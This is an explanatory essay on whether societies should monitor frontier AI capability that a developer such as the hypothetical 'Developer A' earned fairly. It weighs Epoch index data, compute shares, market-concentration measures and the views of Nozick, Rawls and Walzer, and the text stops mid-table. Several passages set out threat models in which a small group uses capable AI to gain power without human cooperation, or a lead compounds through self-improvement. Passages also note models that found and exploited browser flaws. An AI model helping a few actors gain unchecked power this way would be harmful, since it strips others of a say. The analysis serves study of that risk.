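# Should societies monitor concentrated AI capability even when it was fairly earned?

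## Who holds frontier AI capability and how concentrated it is

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and companies that train models at or near that level are called frontier developers. They train very large neural networks on text, images and computer code, which takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and more money than most companies or universities could raise. Training produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so most leading companies keep their weights private and sell access over the internet.

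These models have uneven abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tested six of them on eleven tasks from its own staff's work, and none reliably met its standards (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best did well at coding and data analysis but badly at designing informative experiments. The results in computer security are more alarming. In a test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for November, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users. Such an ability matters even to people who aren't customers of the company that trained the model.

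Governments have long experience with companies that gained their position by fraud or by shutting out rivals, but a company that got ahead by building a better model is a harder case. Whether the public should monitor such an advantage depends partly on how large it is and who holds it.

### The developers and the distances between them

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, share the lead in frontier AI in late 2026. All three released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, and Google Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th. Meta and xAI follow in the United States, and Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China.

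The gap between developers depends on how capability is measured. The most useful measure for comparisons over time is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The table shows a leading model from each of nine developers, taken from a list Epoch AI published with data to June 2026. "Open" means that the developer lets others download the weights.

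| Developer | Country | Model | Released (2026) | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | Closed | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | June | Closed | 161.0 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | Closed | 155.1 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | April | Closed | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | May | Closed | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | June | Open | 152.7 |
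| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | April | Open | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April | Open | 149.7 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta | April | Closed | 148.9 |

These scores have wide margins of error. Epoch's range for Claude Fable 5 was 158 to 169, so a difference of two or three points is weak evidence about which model is better.

The front then closed up. In October, Mantell and Stewart put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, which brought Google closer to the top than it had been since February. In November Bogaart and colleagues reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra drew level within days, according to the blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*. (Epoch revises its scores between editions, so a score from one month does not compare exactly with a score from another.)

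Which model leads in December 2026 depends on what is being measured. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* showed that when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it held the record in mathematics while Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, taking first place from Gemini 4 Carbon. Arena ranks models by having people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them. In its late-November ranking, reproduced in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's models took the first three places, Meta's came fourth, Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh, and OpenAI had nothing in the top ten. Arena measures what users like, which is not the same as what a model can do.

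Leads have also become short. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after March 2023, and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Competition is fierce, but these figures track models, and a company can stay in front for longer than any one of its models does. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

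Epoch puts the Chinese lag over that period at seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. It dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead. That adjustment is one writer's judgement, not a measurement.

Open-weight models, the ones anyone can download, set a limit on how exclusive a capability can stay. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or eight points on the index, according to Epoch AI. In cybersecurity the distance is greater. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3 scored about where the leading closed models had been six or seven months earlier, though they warn that some of the security scores rest on only a few tests. (The four-month figure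 covers 2026 alone, while the seven-month Chinese average goes back to 2023, which is how both can hold although Chinese companies make many of the best open models.)

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in November that the gap between the leading American laboratories is rarely more than a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six months to a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He was explaining why a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model was a "very substantial" sacrifice, so he had a motive to describe the race as close. His figures still roughly agree with Epoch's, which come from public test results.

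### Power, and four things that can be concentrated

A lead of a few months on a test scale matters to people other than customers and investors only if it gives someone power. The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs build on Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, where they define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist.

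Two features of the definition matter for AI. First, it treats power as a capacity, so an actor can have power without using it. For example, the only supplier of a hospital's record system has power over the hospital even if it has never raised a price. Second, the definition doesn't depend on how an actor gained power, so an inventor and a swindler may have the same amount.

Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations or people hold capability, or control over it. At least four different things can be concentrated in AI, and arguments about concentration often go wrong because each side has a different one in mind.

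Development is the training of new models. The table above lists nine developers. Since the summer, three companies have taken all the top places on Epoch's index.

The field is wider in AI services, the business of running models for customers. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 itself, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it through their cloud services. Any company with suitable chips can offer an open-weight model, regardless of who trained it.

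Computing power, or compute, is the stock of chips that companies use to train and run models, and a few companies dominate parts of its supply. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Bogaart and colleagues trace 72 per cent of the compute installed since 2022 to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one. ChinaTalk cites an estimate of 16 to one from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which compared each country's leading laboratories rather than the countries themselves. The ratios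 differ because they measure different things, but all of them show a far larger imbalance in chips than a seven-month gap between the two countries' models would suggest.

Control over what AI systems do is widely spread in one sense, since every customer directs a model by giving it instructions. But the developer decides beforehand which instructions the model will refuse and which customers get which version. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted and to some corporate customers. OpenAI likewise restricts GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing, to security customers it has approved. There are good safety reasons for both restrictions. They also show that users control models only within limits that a company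 sets and can change.

One of the four can be concentrated while another is not. Suppose two companies train every good model, but sell them cheaply to everybody and leave customers free to adapt them. Development is then extremely concentrated, but millions of people with different aims decide what the models do. One person who wanted to turn all that capability to a single end would have to overcome the others.

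Now suppose instead that five companies compete hard, none with a commanding share, and that in each of them eight executives and senior researchers decide what the company trains, what it keeps back and what its own models work on. An economist sees a market with five rivals. The decisions lie with forty people. (The eight is an illustration, not a count of anybody's actual management.)

In the past, forty people in such a position would have needed a great many others to go along with them. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Leaders have to persuade workforces that large that the plan is good, or at least tolerable. If AI systems can do the work, leaders can skip the persuading, and the people with the best systems gain the most. This argument is about where capable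 AI could lead, not how any laboratory runs today. 80,000 Hours also allows that commercial competition could instead put better and better models into everybody's hands.

Policies can affect the supply, development and control of AI differently. Requiring a developer to license its model to twenty more resellers would spread supply without spreading development or control. Subsidizing university computing might widen development a little without changing who makes decisions inside the companies.

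### What a market-share index shows and misses

Economists and competition authorities have a standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market, with shares in per cent. Take an invented market for AI services in which five developers hold 35, 30, 20, 10 and 5 per cent:

35² + 30² + 20² + 10² + 5² = 1,225 + 900 + 400 + 100 + 25 = 2,650

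Squaring the shares gives large firms more weight than small ones. The biggest firm here has seven times the share of the smallest and contributes 49 times as much to the total. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. The invented market scores 2,650, which makes it slightly more concentrated than a market of four equal firms, which would score 2,500.

Under the merger guidelines that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued in December 2023, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. The hypothetical market exceeds both that threshold and the 2,500 used in the 2010 guidelines.

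The same arithmetic gives a rough measure of concentration in the real layers beneath the models, chips and compute. Nvidia's 83 per cent share alone adds 6,889 to the index, which puts the market for AI chips far above both thresholds. Compute could score much lower. If three companies held exactly two-thirds of the world's AI compute in equal parts and very many small owners held the rest, the index would be only about 1,480, and the guidelines would not classify the market as highly concentrated.

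The index has worse gaps than that as a measure of who holds AI capability. It uses market shares, usually shares of sales, so the most capable system in the world could add nothing to the total if its developer used it only in-house. The index also treats each firm as a single unit, so a market gets the same score whether its companies answer to broad, independent boards or to one founder each. And because it measures a single moment, five firms that overtake each other every seven weeks can produce the same score of 2,650 as five firms whose ranking no longer changes, even if the leader in the second group is using its models to build better ones and increasing its lead.

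American authorities use the concentration threshold to screen mergers, so the screen does not cover a company that pulls ahead by training a better model. That is right if the purpose is to stop rivals from buying each other up, but it leaves a legal gap in which such a lead can grow large without any competition official having had an occasion to examine it.

### What the heads of the companies say

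Some leaders of the AI industry worry about concentration too, not only its critics. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026 that he feared a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI and nobody else has a say in how it affects society. *Sam Altman voices fears* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he has named two major risks: humans losing control of AI systems, and one person or company having too much power. Amodei, his chief rival, is less direct about companies, but writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

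Both men run companies that would gain from the concentration they describe, which gives their admission some weight, though both also have commercial motives. Altman went on to complain of people so frightened by AI that they would trade away "a lot of liberty for safety", which Wheatley takes as a swipe at Amodei, who wants binding rules for frontier developers. So part of Altman's fear is that caution will itself put AI in a few hands. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a critic of Amodei and co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar argument in November, saying that rules for frontier laboratories would let the incumbents write the rules and shut out competitors. These people agree that concentrated control is a danger but disagree about which policy would cause it. Their agreement doesn't prove that the danger is large, but it makes it hard for the industry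 to dismiss the subject as an outsider's fantasy.

### Developer A

With an invented company, we can discuss whether its lead deserves attention without drifting into whether the company deserves praise. This is hard with real companies because they have lawsuits, reputations and fans.

Developer A trains frontier models. It has broken no law. It paid to license its training data, and it has made no deals that shut rivals out of chips, customers or staff. It got ahead because its researchers had better ideas and its managers spent money well. Its best model is four months ahead of that of its nearest rival, Developer B. Developer A keeps this model for internal use, mostly research, and offers the public an older one. About twenty people inside the company direct most of its computing power, deciding which models it trains next and what its best model works on.

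A four-month lead is long by recent standards. Only GPT-4, which topped Epoch's index for a year, has held a lead that long. If four months are worth about eight points, as they were for open-weight models in 2026, Developer A's lead over Developer B is larger than the gap between the first and fifth models on the October index. Public rankings would not show this lead, because outsiders have never tested the model.

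The withheld model is also plausible. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and by Amodei's account probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as reported in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post otherwise hostile to the company. On that account, Anthropic acted out of caution. Developer A might also withhold its model out of caution, or because the model earns more doing research than it would as a product, and outsiders could not tell which.

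The usual measures of concentration are of little use in assessing Developer A. It could have the 10 per cent share in the invented market above and still own the best model in the world. Development in its industry is moderately spread out, supply is broad, and its customers direct the older model as they please. But only twenty people, whom nobody outside the company chose, control the newest capability.

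Developer A did nothing wrong to gain its advantage, so a regulator looking for an offence would find none. Does the advantage warrant monitoring anyway? Monitoring here means regularly gathering information about an advantage to understand it, with no finding of fault.

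## What it means for an advantage to be fairly earned

An advantage is fairly earned if its holder gained it by lawful and honest means, without force, fraud or the exclusion of rivals. Developer A is assumed to have earned its advantage this way. Many people would say that nobody therefore has grounds to scrutinise the company, since it built something better than anyone else could and nobody lost anything they owned. This is a serious position, and the American philosopher Robert Nozick gave it its best-known defence.

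### Nozick's entitlement theory

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argued that whether people's holdings are just depends on how they got them. His theory has three principles. Justice in acquisition covers how a person may come to own something previously unowned. Justice in transfer covers how things may pass between people, for example by sale or gift but not by theft or fraud. Rectification covers what to do when somebody has broken the other two. Under this theory, a person who acquired everything in line with these principles is entitled to all of it, however little other people have. Nozick left much of the detail open, and according to Pomona College's *Nozick on Justice*, he thought he could do so because he believed that every rival theory would violate people's rights.

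His most famous example starts with any distribution of money you consider fair, even perfect equality. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star of the 1960s, signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to a home game. A million people come to watch him over the season, so he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Every spectator owned the quarter and chose to spend it on Chamberlain, and people who stayed at home still have what they had before. If the starting point was fair and every step was voluntary, it is hard to say where an injustice came in. To keep the original distribution, the state would have to stop people from paying to watch basketball or keep taking the money back.

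Nozick's argument still has defenders. *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society* (2026) answers two of the best-known objections to it and criticizes leading political philosophers for almost forgetting his position. The idea also persists outside philosophy. American competition law, for instance, does not condemn a monopoly that a company won with a better product.

Developer A's income fits the Chamberlain example well, since customers chose to pay for its models and investors chose to back it. But Chamberlain's fortune only lets him buy what other people are willing to sell, while a frontier model can do things to people who never chose to deal with its developer. Nozick's examples of people who own something that others need help show how his theory handles that difference.

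### The water hole and the medical researcher

John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, held that people may take things from nature as long as they leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick kept a weaker version of this condition, which he called the Lockean proviso. Under this version, taking something unowned doesn't create a full property right if people who can no longer use it end up worse off. Losing the chance to claim the thing doesn't count as being worse off, and neither does losing customers to a new competitor.

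Under Nozick's proviso, nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The same limit applies to a man who owns one of several water holes if all the others dry up, even though he did nothing to cause it. So even one of the theories of justice most favorable to owners allows circumstances to limit a blameless owner's rights. Nozick expected this exception to matter only in catastrophes, and he added in a note that the case would be different if the hole had survived because its owner took special precautions.

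By contrast, on Nozick's view a medical researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can buy may keep it, even if she refuses to sell it except on her own terms. Patients may badly need the drug, but she hasn't made them worse off by taking anything from them. The chemicals are still available, and the drug wouldn't exist without her.

Developer A looks much more like the researcher than like the man in the desert. It made its model, and people who can't use the model are no worse off than if the company had never existed. But the comparison is weaker in two places.

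One difference is that the researcher's chemicals are easy to get, while advanced AI chips come from very few suppliers. If Developer A bought so many chips that nobody else could train a model, it would start to resemble someone who buys up all the water, but it has not done so. Nozick also thought that cornering a supply almost never works, because each purchase raises the price of what remains. And he counted people as harmed only if they were worse off than they would be without private ownership. That baseline is so low that a rival who couldn't afford chips would probably not count as harmed.

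The other weak point is more serious. A drug on a shelf does nothing to anybody, but some AI models can break into other people's computers, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Nozick treated force as a special case. In his account of how a state could arise, one private protection agency becomes a monopoly because it uses force in conflicts as well as competing for customers. He wrote that no similar story could be told about other businesses. That was reasonable in 1974, but it is less obviously true of a company whose product can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Developer A uses its best model mostly for research, and it resembles the researcher only as long as that continues.

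Nozick suggested that a patent should last about as long as others would have taken to discover the invention independently. An inventor takes nothing from people who would otherwise never have had the invention, but others would probably have come up with it eventually. By this standard, if Developer B really is four months behind, a patent on Developer A's advance should last about four months. Developer A has no patent and isn't stopping anyone, so it has no exclusive right that needs to expire. Still, on this view, an innovator who was slightly ahead of everybody else has a weaker exclusive claim than one who made something others would not have found for decades.

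### Would Nozick object to monitoring?

Most of Nozick's argument is about taking things from people or limiting what they may do with them, and monitoring leaves Developer A with its model, its income and its freedom to refuse customers. Nozick still would not accept it, because his ideal state, according to Pomona College's account, would only protect people against force, theft, fraud and broken contracts. It would not include an office that studied successful companies out of general interest. Somebody would also have to pay for that office, and Nozick compared taxes on earnings to forced labour. He would not have welcomed a law that made Developer A's engineers write reports, either.

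Some monitoring requires no force. Anyone may test the models Developer A sells, or estimate its computing power from public records. A government that buys its services can ask for information as a condition of the contract. A strict libertarian would not object to these methods, but they would reveal little about a model the company keeps private.

Compulsory monitoring is harder to defend, but Nozick's own theory offers two possible grounds for it. In his account, whether people are entitled to what they hold depends on facts about the past, which someone has to be able to find out. The limits on the owner of the water hole also apply "once it is known" that his ownership breaks the proviso, and nobody can know that without checking the other holes. Libertarians usually leave this work to courts, which act when a victim complains. That works well for a stolen car but badly when the people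 affected can't see what happened.

Nozick also accepted that people may sometimes prohibit an activity that puts them at risk, provided they compensate those who lose out from the ban. If a ban with compensation can be acceptable, it is hard to see why an inspection with compensation could never be. A Nozickian would reply that officials should prove the risk is real before they inspect, but they may need to inspect to find that proof. The real disagreement is over how much evidence they should have first, and Nozick's theory doesn't settle it. The theory rules out seizing Developer A's model and gives good reasons to keep monitoring narrow and to pay the company's costs, but it does not show that monitoring wrongs the company.

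### Rawls and the effects of many fair bargains

John Rawls, Nozick's main opponent, argued in *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978) that a theory of justice should begin with what he called the basic structure, meaning the way a society's major institutions, such as its constitution, property law and economy, fit together. His reason is also an objection to Nozick. People can only make fair agreements under fair conditions, and a long series of agreements can destroy those conditions even if each one seems fair. Wealth can build up in a few hands until other people no longer have equal opportunities or an equal voice in politics, without any single contract being responsible.

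One AI developer could come to dominate the field through deals that everyone involved was happy with. A talented researcher might join Developer A because it has the most chips, and a cloud company might give it a discount because it is the largest customer. Investors might prefer to back it because it is the leader, and a university might close its AI group because the staff have all left for better jobs. Ten years later, a graduate with a promising idea for a new kind of model could take it only to Developer A.

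That graduate should bother Nozick. One of the benefits he claimed for private property is that there is "no one person or small group whom someone with a new idea must convince". He was right about economies with many owners, but the benefit comes from the number of owners, which private ownership alone doesn't guarantee.

Rawls had his own basketball example, the professional league's draft, in which the worst teams choose new players first and the champions choose last. The league has this rule because the games would become dull if the same team could keep collecting the best players. Rawls used the draft to show that rules can preserve fair conditions without treating winners as wrongdoers. The draft also helps answer Nozick's complaint about constant interference. Teams know the rule before the season starts, just as people know the tax rates before they take a job, so nobody has to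 interrupt individual bargains.

A defender of Nozick can reply that the teams in a league share a product, close games. AI developers never joined a league, and society has no similar interest in keeping them evenly matched. The time scales also differ, since Rawls worried about what happens over generations, while the top position on Epoch AI's index has recently changed hands about every seven weeks. The conditions for fair competition may be getting worse despite this turnover, but that claim would need evidence.

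Rawls's principles apply to institutions, and he thought that companies and individuals could do as they liked within fair rules. His argument therefore supports monitoring the whole industry, to see whether newcomers can still get chips, staff and money, much more than it supports inspecting Developer A just because it is ahead.

### Walzer on success that spreads

The American political theorist Michael Walzer worried less about how much people have than about what it gets them. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argued that different goods should be distributed for different reasons. Medical care should go to people who are ill, public office to people who are qualified or elected, and luxury goods to whoever wants to pay for them. He thought large inequalities within one of these spheres could be fair, but that it was wrong for success in one sphere to let someone take over another, as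 when a rich man bribes a judge.

Under what Walzer called complex equality, a citizen's standing in one area of life can't undercut their standing in another, so a poor person would still get a fair trial. One person may have more money, another more political influence and a third more academic prestige, as long as no single advantage brings all the others with it. Walzer distinguished monopoly, where one group holds nearly all of a good, from dominance, where holding one good gives people command of many others, and he thought dominance was the more important problem.

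Walzer's example of George Pullman shows the difference. Pullman made railway carriages, and in the 1880s he built and owned a town near Chicago for his workers. Walzer accepted that a man could own a factory, but not that owning property entitled Pullman to govern a town, whose residents were citizens as well as employees and tenants. In Walzer's view, Pullman would have had no right to govern the town even if he had paid a fair price for the land.

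On this view, Developer A may have the best model in the world and make as much money from it as it can. The problem would begin if it turned that success into political control. Suppose a defence ministry comes to depend on Developer A's unreleased model to protect its networks. When the government later considers a law that the company dislikes, ministers may decide not to risk a dispute. The company would then have gained influence over legislation through its skill at training neural networks, even though no one had paid a bribe or broken a contract.

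This kind of takeover can be hard to distinguish from ordinary usefulness, because frontier models are general-purpose tools and a good one will be used in hospitals, courts and schools. A hospital that buys software hasn't handed over control of medicine, any more than it does by buying electricity. Walzer also relied on a society's shared understanding of what each good is for, and people have had little time to form one about frontier AI. Developer A has a simpler defence, which is that it hasn't taken over anything. Walzer objects to people who cross from one sphere into another, and Developer A may only be able to. His theory gives the public a reason to notice when someone does cross, but that is difficult if nobody outside the company knows what it can offer governments or which governments have accepted.

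### How power was gained and how it is held

Nozick's theory is about how people came to have things, but legitimacy is a broader idea. Power is legitimate if the people subject to it have good reason to accept it, and that depends partly on what happens after someone gains it. If a mayor wins an honest election and then refuses to publish the city's accounts, the fairness of the vote doesn't justify her refusal.

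The AI company Anthropic draws a similar distinction in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave and that it uses in training them. On illegitimate concentrations of power, the document directs Claude to consider process, accountability and transparency. Process concerns whether people gain power by means widely recognised as fair, rather than through fraud or coercion. Accountability concerns whether the power is subject to real checks and can be contested later. Transparency concerns whether its holders act openly or rely on concealment.

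Developer A does very well on process. Its record on accountability is mixed. It has to obey the law, its customers can leave, and Developer B may catch up within months. But customers can't put much pressure on the company over a model it doesn't sell them, and nobody outside can remove any of the twenty people who decide what that model works on. It does badly on transparency, since it has never let outsiders test the model. This doesn't show that the company is hiding something shameful, and it may have excellent commercial or security reasons for secrecy. But earning its advantage fairly doesn't make it any more accountable or transparent.

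Anthropic wrote this test for a chatbot deciding what to help people with, and the test doesn't bind other companies. It may not bind Anthropic very tightly either. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review decisions about content on its platforms, found Anthropic's aspirations sincere but thought the constitution included little about how the company itself would be held to account.

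A libertarian will object to the comparison with the mayor. A mayor owes voters an account of her power because they lent it to her, but Developer A built its model with its own money. On this view, Developer A owes the public no such account, just as Chamberlain doesn't have to publish his training diary.

This is a good objection when an advantage affects only its owner and the people who choose to deal with him. Spectators who are tired of Chamberlain can stay at home. The objection is weaker when an advantage gives its holder power over people who have no such choice, because they have an interest in how it is used, whoever paid for it. Some philosophers call it domination when one person can interfere with another at will, even if he never does. The strength of the objection therefore depends on a factual question, which is how much power over outsiders a capability lead gives. A chess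 program gives none, but a model that can break into computers probably gives quite a lot.

### Are real advantages this clean?

Developer A is hypothetical, so we can assume its history is spotless without proving it. Real companies have benefited more from luck and help, and some have faced more lawsuits.

In a February 2026 interview, the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath asked Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whether he was the best person for his position. Amodei answered that there was "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading AI companies. He added that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with the concentration of power, which had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident" (The Singju Post, *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that some AI companies owed part of their power to pure chance, which seems a little broader than what he said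 in the transcript.

Earlier in the same interview, he gave an account that involved much less luck. He said that in 2019 he and his future co-founders were convinced that models would improve enormously if developers gave them more data and computing power, which many people didn't believe at the time. They turned out to be right. Both accounts can be true, because someone can make a clever bet and still be lucky that it pays off so quickly and on such a scale.

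Luck doesn't weaken Nozick's argument. Chamberlain did nothing to earn his height of over seven feet, but Nozick thought he was entitled to the ticket money anyway. Being entitled to something is different from deserving it. But people often defend successful companies by saying that they deserve to be in charge because they were the best, and luck does weaken that defence. It also matters for Kamath's question. Even if the race is completely fair, the qualities that help someone build a frontier model may not be the ones you would look for in a person with a great deal of power. Amodei concluded that there should be checks. He pointed to a trust that appoints most of Anthropic's board and whose members have no financial stake in the company, and he said that governments and voters should have a say too.

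Every frontier developer had help from public research. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that Amodei says drew his attention to AI, came from the University of Toronto in 2012. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and anyone could use it.

Building on published research doesn't by itself mean that AI developers owe the public control over their models. Nozick rejected the idea that people acquire a debt whenever they benefit from something others chose to provide. Published research also resembles the chemicals in his drug example, because one company's use of it leaves just as much for everybody else. For the same reason, it can't explain why Developer A is ahead of Developer B, which read the same papers. It does make the story of the lone inventor less convincing, because a company's own work is the last part of a long joint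 effort.

Training data raises a more direct challenge, because some of it may have been taken unlawfully. In June 2025, in a lawsuit by a group of authors against Anthropic, a federal judge in California held that training a model on books was fair use, which means that American copyright law allowed it without the authors' permission. But he said this did not excuse the company for downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In a similar case against Meta, another judge in the same court ruled for the company because the authors presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He warned that other authors might win with a better case.

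These rulings show what Nozick's third principle would mean in practice, though they don't settle whether AI companies earned their position fairly. If a company took books without paying, it owes something to their authors. The public doesn't gain a claim to the company's model, and that complaint ends once the company has paid the authors properly. It is much harder to say how much of a company's lead came from the disputed books. If all the leading developers used similar material, it may have improved every model without changing how they ranked.

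The Anthropic case also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a company's history. The details of the downloads became public because authors sued and a court examined the evidence. A thought experiment can simply assume that an advantage was fairly earned, but with a real company someone has to examine the records to find out.

### What Developer A can fairly claim

A government might consider four measures against Developer A: seizing its best model, fining it for being too far ahead, forbidding it to use the model for cyberattacks, and requiring it to report the model's test results to a public body every three months.

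A company that earned its advantage fairly has a strong answer to calls for restitution or punishment. It took the model from nobody, so there is no earlier owner to return it to, and it did nothing that would deserve a fine. A government that ignored this would also give every other company reason to fear success. Rawls and Walzer would not object to the company on these points, since Rawls wanted general rules that people know in advance and Walzer accepted that someone could be far ahead in one field.

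The history is irrelevant to the ban on cyberattacks. Owning a car honestly doesn't entitle anyone to drive it through a neighbour's fence.

The reporting requirement is the difficult one. Developer A can fairly say that it should not be treated as a suspect, that it should not have to give its secrets to Developer B, and that the work should not cost it much. These are good reasons to design the requirement carefully. But "we earned it" is a defense against an accusation of wrongdoing, and the government is not accusing Developer A of wrongdoing when it asks for test results. The government still has to give a positive reason for wanting the information, and the strength of that reason depends on whether Developer A's four-month lead is likely to disappear by itself or to grow.

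## How an AI lead can compound, and what erodes it

A lead compounds when it helps the holder extend it. This happens to some degree in many industries; a successful carmaker, for example, can afford better factories. AI developers have a further advantage because their product can help design its successor. But rivals also learn from whoever is ahead, so Developer A's four-month lead could grow or shrink depending on which process is faster.

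### Three feedback loops

The research loop gets the most attention. A good model helps a developer's staff build a better one, which helps them more. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company recounts how people first used chatbots for short pieces of code, which they copied into their own files, and later let coding agents write entire files. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps.)

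A team of economists, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, split this loop into two links. More efficient algorithms let a developer train a more capable model on the same chips, and the more capable model helps find still more efficient algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. Suppose that algorithms 1 per cent more efficient make a model 0.5 per cent more capable, and that a model 1 per cent more capable speeds up discovery by 0.8 per cent. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. (These numbers are invented.)

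In another loop, a better model earns more revenue, which the developer spends on chips for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already within single companies, though they note that investors still provide most of the laboratories' budgets. The loop therefore depends partly on what investors expect. Developer A weakens it by keeping its best model in-house, because customers pay only for the older one.

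The leading developer may also attract more customers and staff. Customers bring data as well as money. When a programmer corrects a model's code, the developer learns where the model fails. Researchers like to work where the chips and the best models are. The economists' model includes data but not the movement of researchers, which could strengthen or weaken a lead, since researchers also leave to start competitors, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.

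Any of these loops can be held back by its slowest part. Suppose writing code takes 80 per cent of the time on a project and AI makes it instant. The other 20 per cent still takes as long as before, so the project goes at most five times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude produced more code and human review became the bottleneck.

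Easy improvements also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. Some software also has limited room for improvement. If a program already uses its chips at half their maximum efficiency, further optimization can at most double its speed. AI could therefore bring a burst of progress that fades once the agents have made the improvements they are good at.

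### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose the useful output of Developer A's models doubles every four months, and Developer B follows the same path four months later. Developer A's output is then always twice Developer B's. If AI speeds up research until output doubles every month, the same four-month lead spans four doublings, so Developer A's output is 2⁴ = 16 times Developer B's. This is why Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects a lead of a few months to matter far more once AI greatly accelerates research.

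Whether doubling times shorten depends on how the current level of capability affects the speed of progress. Write A for capability and let it grow as

dA/dt = kA^φ

Here k stands for outside inputs such as staff and chips, which are held fixed for now, and φ (phi) measures how strongly better models speed up further progress. If φ is 0, progress continues at the same speed however good the models are. If φ is 1, capability grows by the same percentage every month. If φ is above 1, that percentage rises as the models improve.

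When φ is 1, the solution is A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. A follower on the same path with a delay of τ months has A₀e^(k(t−τ)), so the ratio of leader to follower is e^(kτ) and never changes. For any other φ, the solution is

A = [A₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)kt]^(1/(1−φ))

The leader's and follower's square brackets always differ by (1−φ)kτ. If φ is below 1, both brackets grow without limit, so this fixed difference becomes negligible relative to them and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's tends to 1. If φ is above 1, both brackets shrink, and the leader's reaches zero first. The leader's capability therefore goes to infinity while the follower's is still finite, so the ratio grows without limit.

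The table shows what happens to a four-month lead that is worth a factor of 2 today, under three values of φ chosen only for illustration.

| φ | Today | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months |
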